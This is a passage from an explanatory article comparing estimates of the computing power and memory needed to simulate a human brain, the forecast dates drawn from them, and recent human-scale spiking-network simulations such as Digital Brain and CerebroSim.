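AI Impacts presents the method as a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation. The method avoids guessing how many operations a signal takes, but it uses the same two biological quantities as Furber's estimate, the number of synapses and their firing rate, so a mistake in either would affect both estimates. The comparison also assumes that following a link in the benchmark is about as hard as delivering a spike, although the benchmark's points have 32 links each on average and a neuron has thousands.

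One can convert the TEPS estimate to FLOP/s by assuming that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic. AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s in a small sample of computers. At that ratio, the brain's equivalent would be roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers built those computers, and there's no strong reason to expect it to hold for a brain. The original TEPS estimate is more useful for the forecast, as a minimum for the communication needed to simulate spiking neurons.

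### Matching the brain's performance

Carlsmith sorted the ways of estimating the brain's computing power into four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modeling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Furber's count is of this type.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up, as Moravec did.
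- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves around, as AI Impacts did.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, on the order of 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 2 × 10^22 bits per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than limits of this kind allow.

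Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which he thought plausibly put the answer between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He judged it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain at its tasks, if someone could write suitable software, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his personal judgments. His background is in philosophy, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward lower numbers.

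Carlsmith estimated a different quantity from the N in the forecast. He asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as writing a competent review of a scientific paper within a week. He defined a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs, so nothing inside the computer had to resemble a neuron. He explicitly excluded phenomenal consciousness from the definition, to the extent that it is something other than such a relationship. In the terms used so far, a computer that met his standard could be a simulation without being an emulation.

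The difference can be enormous, as Carlsmith's example of a computer chip shows. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so that estimate would be 200,000 times too high, though it might be reasonable for simulating the transistors themselves.

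Similar simplifications might work for a brain. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be described with about ten variables. A computer might need only those ten to do the network's job, but researchers who want to silence one neuron and see what happens to the rest would still need every neuron in the model. So even if Carlsmith's 10^15 is correct, it can't be used to estimate the computing power needed for the experiments that Schons and others have in mind. The energy limit doesn't apply to a brain model either. The brain's molecules move without any calculation, but a computer has to calculate where each one goes, so Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^43 can exceed the limit without contradiction.

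### Memory and the links between processors

Carlsmith assumed that the computer would have enough memory and communication to make full use of its arithmetic. He warned that his figures therefore can't be used to tell which actual computers would be good enough. In large brain models, memory and communication usually reach their limits before arithmetic does.

When a model neuron fires, the computer looks up its synapses, often thousands of them, and fetches the strength and delay of each. It then adds a number to the input of each receiving neuron. The addition is quick, but the receiving neurons are scattered across the computer's memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The full-scale run in *CerebroSim*, for example, ran at only about 1 percent of the hardware's peak speed.

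Decades of chip development have made the imbalance worse. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the speed but only 540 times the memory. Data transfer speed has lagged too. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the data rate of memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and that of the links between chips by 1.4. They also cite a 2020 analysis in which memory and links were the key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation it covered, from point neurons to multi-compartment models.

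#### Storing the synapses

Furber allowed one byte per synapse, which is enough to record its strength. A model also has to record the signal's delay and which neuron the synapse leads to. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, unless programmers compress the addresses.

The human-scale CerebroSim model needs at least 4,608 nodes (individual computers) of the LineShine supercomputer to fit in memory. Together, those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, close to the top of the range from the per-neuron calculation.

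Programmers can save memory by not storing the synapses. CerebroSim can generate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires, and the same seed always produces the same connections. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. Izhikevich had used a similar method in an earlier brain simulation because he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses.

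Regenerating the connections from a seed works because they are random and never change. A computer can't regenerate a measured connectome this way, and it has to store the current strength of any synapse that learns. More realistic wiring would therefore need more memory, even with the same number of neurons and synapses.

#### Delivering the spikes

Furber estimated in 2004 that each node in a 100,000-node machine would need links of about one gigabit per second, and called that "quite manageable". LineShine's nodes have links 1,600 times as fast. The remaining difficulty is that brain models send huge numbers of tiny messages. CerebroSim's messages average 357 bytes, but a typical network link only approaches its full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sending 357-byte messages would use about 4.4 percent of the link's capacity. Each of the program's processes also has to send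 messages to about 19,000 others on average.

Processors also lose time waiting for one another. A neuron can't take its next step until the computer knows which spikes have reached it, so a single slow processor can hold up the rest. *OACM* (2026), a proposal for reducing these delays, names waiting and floods of small packets as severe bottlenecks in large simulations. CerebroSim's programmers reduced the problem by bundling messages headed the same way. They also took advantage of the time spikes take to travel along real nerve fibers. In the model, a spike arrives an average of about 76 steps after it is sent, so the computer can transmit it while it continues calculating.

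### The estimates compared

By most estimates, a human-sized network of simple spiking neurons would need between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s and a petabyte or more of memory. The much higher estimates apply only if the model has to include the brain's chemistry.

| Source | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 calculations per second | Doing the brain's work with efficient programs, scaled up from the retina |
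| Furber | 10^17 instructions per second | Delivering signals across 10^15 synapses at tens of spikes per second |
| Furber's method with newer figures | 10^15 instructions per second | Delivering signals across 10^14 synapses at one spike per second |
| Mouse cost per neuron from Zanichelli and colleagues, times 86 billion | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s; 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes | Running fairly simple model neurons that form no long-term memories |
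| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 FLOP/s | Emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 FLOP/s | Emulating it with concentrations of small molecules |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 FLOP/s | Emulating the random behavior of single molecules |
| AI Impacts | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | Signals crossing the brain's synapses, with no arithmetic included |
| Landauer's principle | 2 × 10^22 erasures per second | The most the brain itself could perform on 20 watts |
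| Carlsmith | 10^15 FLOP/s probably enough; under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed | Matching the brain's performance on tasks, by any method |

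## Dates drawn from the growth of computing power

Once forecasters have a figure for the computing power a brain model needs, they can turn it into a date by assuming how fast computers improve. Most use a version of Moore's law, originally the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters apply it more loosely, to the speed of computers or to the speed a dollar buys. If that speed doubles at a steady rate, then:

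year = starting year + doubling time × log2(power needed ÷ power available)

The log2 term is the number of doublings needed. A computer that is eight times too slow needs three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Steven Novella worked through an example in *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* in 2009. Blue Brain's supercomputer could simulate about 10,000 neurons at the time, and he took the human brain to have 100 billion, so he needed ten million times as much power. He assumed a doubling every 18 months:

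- log2(10,000,000) = about 23.3 doublings
- 23.3 doublings × 1.5 years = about 35 years
- 2009 + 35 = 2044

Novella himself gave 36 years, which is the result of rounding up to 24 doublings.

An error in the estimate of the computing power needed changes the date relatively little. If the model had to be 10,000 times more detailed than Blue Brain's, that would add about 13 doublings, or 20 years. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that exact numbers are unnecessary because a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. An error in the doubling time can change the date more because it applies to every doubling. With Novella's shortfall, a doubling time of 12 months gives 2032 and one of 24 months gives 2055.

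### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

One of the best-known dates comes from Moravec's retina-based estimate of 10^14 calculations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), so his target was 100 million MIPS. By his account, the doubling time for computing power had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

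An individual AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, which was 200,000 times too little. Closing that gap takes 17.6 doublings, which would be complete by about 2016 at the fastest of Moravec's three rates, 2024 at the middle rate and 2033 at the slowest. His forecast of the 2020s was therefore fairly cautious by his own figures.

Moravec's budget of $1,000 also made his predicted date later. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of 100 of his target. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he thought nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one human when real humans were plentiful and cheap.

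The hardware forecast held up well. Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, ten times Moravec's target if an instruction counts as one floating-point operation. High-end graphics cards for home computers now reach 10^14 FLOP/s, although they cost more than $1,000.

Moravec expected humanlike robots to follow, and eventually machines that could discuss any subject as intelligently as a person. He wrote that the presence of minds in them would then be "self-evident". He wasn't forecasting a brain model, and he said his figure was probably too low for simulating real neurons.

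The inventor Ray Kurzweil kept the $1,000 budget but raised the computing requirement. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16 for reproducing what the brain's regions do and 10^19 for simulating neurons in detail, which he thought might be necessary to copy a particular person.

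Personal computers in 2005 performed about 10^9 calculations per second, so Kurzweil's lower figure, like Novella's, was ten million times higher than what they could do. He expected ordinary processors to close this gap by 2025, which would require their speed to double about every ten months. He then revised the date to about 2020, because special-purpose chips or idle computers on the Internet could supply extra power. He expected the software to take roughly another decade.

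Kurzweil correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, as Japan's K computer did in 2011. He was wrong that a $1,000 machine would match that speed by about 2020. The V100 graphics processor, still widely used that year, cost several times as much and was 100 times too slow. With a doubling time of 18 months, the gap would close in 2040.

The same optimism affected Kurzweil's margin for error. He wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times too low, the consequences he forecast would arrive only about eight years later, and if it was a billion times too low, about 21 years later. Those delays imply that computing power doubles every eight to ten months. If it doubled every 18 months, the delays would be 15 and 45 years.

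Kurzweil predicted in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that machines would claim to have feelings and be very convincing. That could come true whether or not they feel anything. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil* lists his prediction that computers would simulate the entire human brain in 2025. By 2025, Lu and colleagues had described a model as large as the human brain, but without its wiring.

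Both men were mainly forecasting machine intelligence. AI has since reached expert level at many tasks, including mathematics and programming, without simulating a brain. A forecast of when machines will become intelligent therefore can't be used to date a brain model, even if the forecaster started from a count of neurons.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's range of dates

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast a separate date for a brain model at each level of detail. They assumed that Moore's law continues unchanged, that the model runs in real time and that the project spends $1 million on its computer. They used two growth rates for the computing power that a dollar buys. The cautious rate, based on ordinary computers, is tenfold every 6.4 years, and the optimistic rate, based on supercomputers, is tenfold every 3.7 years.

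| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Ion channels and compartments | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

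For a model with ion channels, the two columns are 35 years apart. Some of this gap seems to come from a mistake in the budget. The supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, and they match Sandberg and Bostrom's formula only if the project also spends $100 million. With a budget of $1 million, the formula gives 2026 for spiking neurons and 2041 for ion channels.

Their main conclusion was that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a model with ion channels is detailed enough. That still holds after the correction, but on the slower trend it would take a budget of $1 billion to get there by 2049.

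Supercomputer speeds have grown more slowly than the optimistic column requires. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test, three years after the date for spiking neurons. Between Roadrunner in 2008 and El Capitan in 2024, the top speed rose about 1,700-fold, or tenfold every five years. El Capitan cost several times as much as Roadrunner, so computing power per dollar grew even more slowly.

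The forecast for memory was less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a network of spiking neurons needs 8 petabytes of memory, and that $1 million would buy that much by 2019. El Capitan, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Fast memory is more expensive than ordinary memory, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected speed to be a more serious obstacle than memory.

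### Markram's ten years

Markram reasoned in fewer steps and gave a much earlier date. In 2008 he told Lehrer that his team would have a complete rat brain in two years. He also said he could model a human brain on a single machine within ten years if computing speeds kept growing exponentially and energy efficiency improved. He estimated that with the chips of the time, the electricity would cost about $3 billion a year.

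In his 2009 talk, also published as *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram said that simulating one neuron took the power of a laptop. He promised that if his team built a working brain model within ten years, they would send a hologram to talk to the conference audience, implying that the model could hold a conversation.

The formula implies that computing power would have had to double about every five months for him to get from 10,000 neurons to 100 billion in ten years. Ten million times the power of Blue Brain's machine is 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the supercomputer El Capitan, five years after his deadline, had less than a hundredth of that.

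Markram's 2012 essay gave a new schedule, with complete simulations of a rodent brain in 2014 and a human brain in 2023. The exascale computer he called for would have given each neuron about 1/200 of the computing power that Blue Brain had used per neuron, so his team would have had to simplify the neurons, make the software more efficient, or accept a model that ran slower than real time.

Exascale computers arrived before the 2023 deadline, but the brain models did not. The Allen Institute didn't announce its model of even the mouse cortex, which is only part of a rodent brain, until 2025.

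### The Human Brain Project

Markram's 2012 essay was also a pitch for funding. The European Union was about to choose two research projects and give each up to €1 billion over ten years, and Markram's Human Brain Project was one of six competitors. It won, alongside a project on the material graphene, and began in October 2013.

The project was in trouble within a year. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* recounts how Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its work on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and think. A network of 18 laboratories left. In July 2014, more than 150 scientists signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Three days later, *Brainstorm* (2014), an article on the news site Science|Business, reported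 that more than 500 people had signed and were threatening a boycott.

Some of the critics' complaints were about management, including opaque decisions. Others challenged the forecast itself, because the critics thought neuroscientists had to do more basic research before anyone could usefully simulate a brain. Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, argued in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the Human Brain Project was a narrow computing project without a realistic plan for understanding brain function. If the critics were right, Markram could have had all the computing power he asked for and still not have known how to use it to simulate a brain.

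The European Union appointed an independent committee, which recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back and setting clearer goals. In February 2015, the project's board of directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger board. Markram said of the dispute that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

By the time it ended in September 2023, the project had received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union. Its closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, lists more than 500 researchers, 155 institutions and over 3,000 publications. Its scientists produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They started a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether a model built from a patient's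 brain scans helps surgeons find where seizures begin. They also built EBRAINS, an online platform where other researchers can use the project's data and simulation tools.

The Human Brain Project did not simulate a whole human brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who was a member of the project. An expert panel appointed by the European Commission was much more positive and found that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. The panel was assessing what the project had contributed, while Frégnac was looking for an account of the brain as a whole, so their judgments don't really conflict.

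The project was an imperfect test of Markram's schedule because it received only about 60 percent of the promised money and its leaders changed direction several times. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubted that it would have won the funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he was right, the ten-year date may reflect competition for large grants more than what Markram's colleagues expected to achieve.

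### Assumptions about growth, price and speed

Computing power per dollar has not grown at a steady rate. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted curves to 20-year stretches of computer history, the time for a tenfold gain clustered around 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years. Novella's ten-million-fold gap would take 25 years to close at the fastest of these rates and 61 at the slowest.

Moravec thought growth would continue because earlier warnings had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, engineers wrote many articles saying that chips were near their limits, but progress then sped up. That's a fair reason to distrust confident predictions that growth will end, but it doesn't show that growth will keep the same pace. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study that identified heat as the main coming problem and predicted that the existing technology would top out between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. They estimate that a model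 with ion channels requires 10^22, so it might never be possible to run one without a new kind of hardware.

Forecasters also have to choose between tracking the computing power a dollar buys and the power of the largest machine. A $100 million supercomputer costs 100,000 times as much as Moravec's home computer. If power rises in proportion to price, the supercomputer reaches a given power 17 doublings, or 25 years, earlier. It is the better guide for a research project, since scientists need only one model to begin experiments. They would still have to pay for computing time, which *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* estimates at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for one human emulation running at up to about five times real speed.

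An experiment may not need to run in real time. Researchers who accept a model that runs 1,000 times slower than a brain need ten fewer doublings of computing power, which saves 15 years. They could simulate ten seconds of activity in under three hours, which might be enough to study the response to a flash of light. Simulating a night's sleep would take eleven months. The computer would still need enough memory to hold the whole model.

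Forecasters usually count a computer's advertised speed, but a brain model may run far slower. Supercomputer rankings rely on the Linpack test, which keeps a machine's arithmetic units busy solving a large set of equations. A hundredfold loss of speed like CerebroSim's adds almost seven doublings, or ten years, to the forecast. Better chips won't necessarily reduce that loss, because memory has improved more slowly than chips have. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory access times took about 19 years to improve tenfold.

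These choices can determine whether the estimated date is in the past or the future. Suppose a network of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time, and the program achieves 1 percent of the computer's advertised speed. The network then needs a machine rated at 10^20 FLOP/s. If computing speed doubles every 18 months from El Capitan's level in 2024, the formula gives 2033. If the network can run 1,000 times slower than real time, El Capitan is already 17 times as fast as necessary.

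## Simulations that have reached human scale

Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable model neuron, finished the first simulation with as many neurons as a human brain in October 2005. His network had 100 billion neurons and almost 1,000 trillion synapses, and he ran it on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Izhikevich wanted to learn what such a large simulation requires, and didn't expect one second of activity to contribute much to neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for a network of spiking neurons are later than 2005 mainly because they assumed the model would run in real time.

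### From cat scale to human scale

Later teams tried to make large networks run faster and to wire them more like a brain. In 2009, Modha's group at IBM ran the cat-scale simulation that Markram called a hoax. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses and ran on 147,456 processors. Lu and colleagues report that it ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in its neurons' average firing rate. They list that rate as 19.1 spikes per second, which works out to about 12,000 times slower than real time.

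In 2012, IBM researchers simulated a network of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, 388 times slower than real time. They used Compass, a program that simulates IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chips, and patterned the wiring on a macaque's brain. The network had about 250 synapses per neuron, a fifth of the lowest estimate for humans.

In Japan, Jun Igarashi and colleagues used the K computer, which had 82,944 nodes available for such runs. They simulated a sheet of cortex with 6 billion neurons, and in 2020 they reported a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion. Their program divides layers of tissue into tiles, which suits the cerebellum because its circuit repeats. The cerebellum simulation ran several hundred times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues list it as 416 times slower.

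Igarashi and colleagues then combined cortex, thalamus and cerebellum on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. Their network had 45 billion neurons, about half as many as a human brain, and 35 trillion synapses. It reproduced beta and gamma waves, two fast rhythms of the resting brain. RIKEN Center for Computational Science's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) presents this as the world's first human-scale simulation, although Izhikevich's network was larger.

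The table adds three recent simulations: Digital Brain, which is the human-scale model by Lu and colleagues; the Allen Institute's mouse cortex; and CerebroSim.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model neuron | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Point, two variables | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, cat scale | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point, two variables | 147,456 processors | about 12,000 |
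| IBM, Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point, integrate-and-fire | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| K computer, cortex | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point, integrate-and-fire | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| K computer, cerebellum | 68 billion | not listed | Point | 82,944 nodes | several hundred |
| Fugaku, human scale | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Point | Fugaku | not given |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point, integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
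| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments, with ion channels | 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point, integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | not given |

The last column isn't a fair ranking of the programs, because networks that fire more often take longer to simulate and the runs used different step lengths. The Compass and Digital Brain runs used steps of 1 millisecond, while the K computer runs used steps of 0.1 milliseconds and so had ten times as many to calculate for each simulated second.

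### Digital Brain and one man's scans

Most of these teams reported little more than the size and speed of their simulations. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) also compared their model with a real brain. They scanned one person, Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University in Shanghai, who led the work, and used his scans both to build the model and to test it.

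The figure of 47.8 trillion synapses is probably too generous. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs and each neuron in the cerebellum 100:

16.3 billion × 1,000 + 69 billion × 100 = about 23 trillion

The remaining regions bring the total to about 24 trillion connections. Each connection acts through two types of receptor, and counting these separately gives 47.8 trillion. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the model has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, because they assume a brain has 1,000 trillion.

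Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons averaged about 7 spikes per second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30. Both rates are well above the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith considered realistic for a whole brain. The computer's peak speed was about 151 petaFLOP/s. If speed scaled perfectly with hardware, running the simulation in real time at the lower firing rate would take 65 × 151 petaFLOP/s, or 9.8 exaFLOP/s. That is almost six times El Capitan's speed, even though the simulated network had fewer synapses than a human brain.

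Lu and colleagues compared the simulation with Feng's brain using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The program counted the spikes in each voxel, a small cube of the scanned brain, and used a standard model of blood flow to turn the counts into a simulated scan. It compared this with the real scan every 0.8 seconds and adjusted synapse strengths to reduce the difference. They tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons this way, then used the results to set the synapses of the full one.

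While Feng was at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But this mostly shows that the method can tune the model to follow a scan, because the model was tuned to the same recording it was tested against.

In a second, harder test, Feng looked at pictures and rated how pleasant he found them, in 30 trials. The model has no eyes, so the team tuned the input to its primary visual cortex until that area matched Feng's scans, with a correlation of 0.98. They left the other regions at their resting settings and let the activity spread. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53. It reached 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem, and regions with more connections to the visual area tended to match better. The match outside the visual area is better evidence that the large-scale wiring is roughly right, because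 the team hadn't tuned those regions to the task.

Lu and colleagues also used the model's activity to predict Feng's ratings, with a formula they had worked out from his real brain activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings. But the model's input came from his own visual cortex during the same trials, so that signal may already have contained some information about his reaction. Lu and colleagues don't report how well the signal predicts the ratings on its own, so it's unclear how much the simulation added.

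They acknowledge other weaknesses. Their scans show when two regions are connected but not which way the signals travel. The model leaves out the signal delays of real nerve fibers, and its synapses don't change through learning. They also concede that matching blood-oxygen signals is limited evidence of the model's value to neuroscience. Wang and Aimone similarly think the experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

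### A mouse cortex with far more detail

The simulated mouse cortex that the Allen Institute announced in November 2025 has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as Digital Brain, but models each one in much more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), the Japanese announcement of the model, describes neurons with realistic branching shapes. Current spreads through the branches, calcium levels change, and 15 types of ion channel open and close. The network covers 86 brain regions, and its designers used the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and connections.

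Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side of the project, told GeekWire that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds. He said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. In 2005, for example, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 11 billion synapses and 22 million neurons, each with several compartments. Lu and colleagues list that run as 5,942 times slower than real time.

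Even this model simplifies its neurons. Neulite, the project behind the simulation software, calls them "perisomatic" models, which have ion channels around the cell body and branches that conduct current passively. The branches therefore can't produce local spikes.

The run gives a rough check on estimates of the computing power needed for ion channels. *CerebroSim* cites an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for it. If that speed applies to the 32-second run, then:

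- Operations per second of brain time: 7.31 × 10^15 × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17
- Per neuron: 2.3 × 10^17 ÷ 9 million = 2.6 × 10^10
- For 86 billion such neurons: 2.2 × 10^21

A human brain at this level of detail would therefore need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^22 for a model with ion channels was only about five times higher. El Capitan would be more than a thousand times too slow, even if the program could use its full rated speed.

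Arkhipov thinks a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. He told GeekWire that a simulation can be technically feasible without being biologically realistic. His model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and no detailed sensory input. He said much better models would need much more data than researchers have now.

### How CerebroSim builds a brain from scans

CerebroSim has as many neurons as Digital Brain and at least twice as many synapses. Guangnan Feng, Yutong Lu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou ran it on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Like Digital Brain, CerebroSim starts from scans that show brain tissue and bundles of nerve fibers but not individual neurons.

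The first scan shows how much gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, is in each voxel. The program assigns neurons in proportion to that volume. The cortex gets about 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels, an average of roughly 870,000 each. The cerebellum and the deeper parts of the brain get the remaining 70 billion in 1,536 voxels, or about 46 million each, so the model represents them much more coarsely.

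The second scan tracks the movement of water, which flows more easily along nerve fibers than across them. Researchers use this movement to estimate how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. The program turns these connection strengths into probabilities by dividing each one by the total for the voxel where the connection starts. If voxel A has connection strengths of 30 with B, 50 with C and 20 with D, a long-range connection that starts in A has a 30 percent chance of ending in B, 50 percent in C and 20 percent in D.

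The program then picks the neurons at each end at random. Within each voxel, it follows a general plan for how groups of excitatory and inhibitory neurons connect. It draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve. Random background input represents signals from outside the network.

With a different random seed, the program would create another set of 100 trillion synapses that fits the scans equally well. CerebroSim is therefore one of an enormous number of networks that fit the scans, and there is no reason to think it is the one in the scanned person's brain.

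### Regenerating synapses and sending spikes

CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed instead of storing them. It makes the seed by combining the neuron's identification number with numbers for the groups of cells it connects, the part of the computer doing the work, and the whole simulation. A random number generator turns the seed into a list of receiving neurons, with the strength and delay of each synapse. The computer only has to store an index of which groups connect and the rules for connecting them.

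It's unclear how much the full-scale run depended on this method. *CerebroSim* measures the saving only in a test on 144 nodes, and the smallest set of nodes that can hold the whole model has about 27 bytes of memory per synapse. That would probably be enough to store the synapses outright.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, also estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could run a network of this size, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They ran networks on up to 1,024 graphics processors. For larger machines, they had a single node build its share of the network and measured the time and memory it used.

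The next task is to deliver the spikes. In a standard method, every process (a separately running copy of the program) receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need. CerebroSim has 16 processes on each node, or 294,912 in total, so most of that traffic would be useless. Its programmers replaced this method with a relay:

1. When a neuron fires, its process sends the spike along a fixed route toward the processes that simulate the receiving neurons.
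2. Each process on the route keeps the spikes that its own neurons need. It sorts the rest by their next stop and forwards them in larger packets.
3. Spikes due in the current time step travel first. Any spare capacity carries spikes that aren't due until later.
4. The receiving process holds an early spike until the correct step, so faster delivery doesn't change the activity of the network.
5. Within each process, every thread (a stream of instructions running alongside others) updates its own set of neurons. Two threads never try to change the same neuron at once.

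The relay made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster than the standard method did.

### The speed of the full run

*CerebroSim* reports a sustained speed of 24.44 petaFLOP/s. Each node has a peak speed of 120.6 teraFLOP/s, so the share of the hardware's speed that the program used is:

- Peak speed of the nodes: 18,432 × 120.6 teraFLOP/s = 2,223 petaFLOP/s
- Share used: 24.44 ÷ 2,223 = 1.1 percent

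The share was similarly low in the mouse cortex run, which used under 2 percent of Fugaku's speed.

The main phase of the simulation took about 2,900 seconds (48 minutes) of computing time. The paper doesn't state how much simulated time this covered or the length of each time step, so readers can't work out the slowdown. The run was about 2,900 times slower than real time if it simulated one second, but only about 50 times slower if it simulated a minute.

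The forecast depends on N, the number of operations needed per second of brain activity. Dividing the roughly 7 × 10^19 operations the computer performed in the main phase by the brain time simulated would give N, but the brain time is missing. The largest recent run therefore shows that a network of this size fits on an existing computer, but not how fast a computer has to be.

### CerebroSim's biological results

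The biological results are two plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons, fewer than one in ten million of those in the model. The neurons come from four voxels in the part of the cortex that processes touch. One plot shows a normal condition and the other an epileptic one.

In the normal condition, the neurons fire steadily, and excitation and inhibition stay balanced. In the epileptic condition, excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters, especially in the upper and middle layers of the cortex, and the inhibitory neurons follow them less closely. The programmers interpret this as a loss of coordination between excitation and inhibition. That's plausible, but they don't explain what they changed in the model to make it epileptic or compare either plot with recordings from people. A network of a few thousand neurons might well produce similar plots, so the results don't show what the rest of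 the 86 billion neurons contribute.

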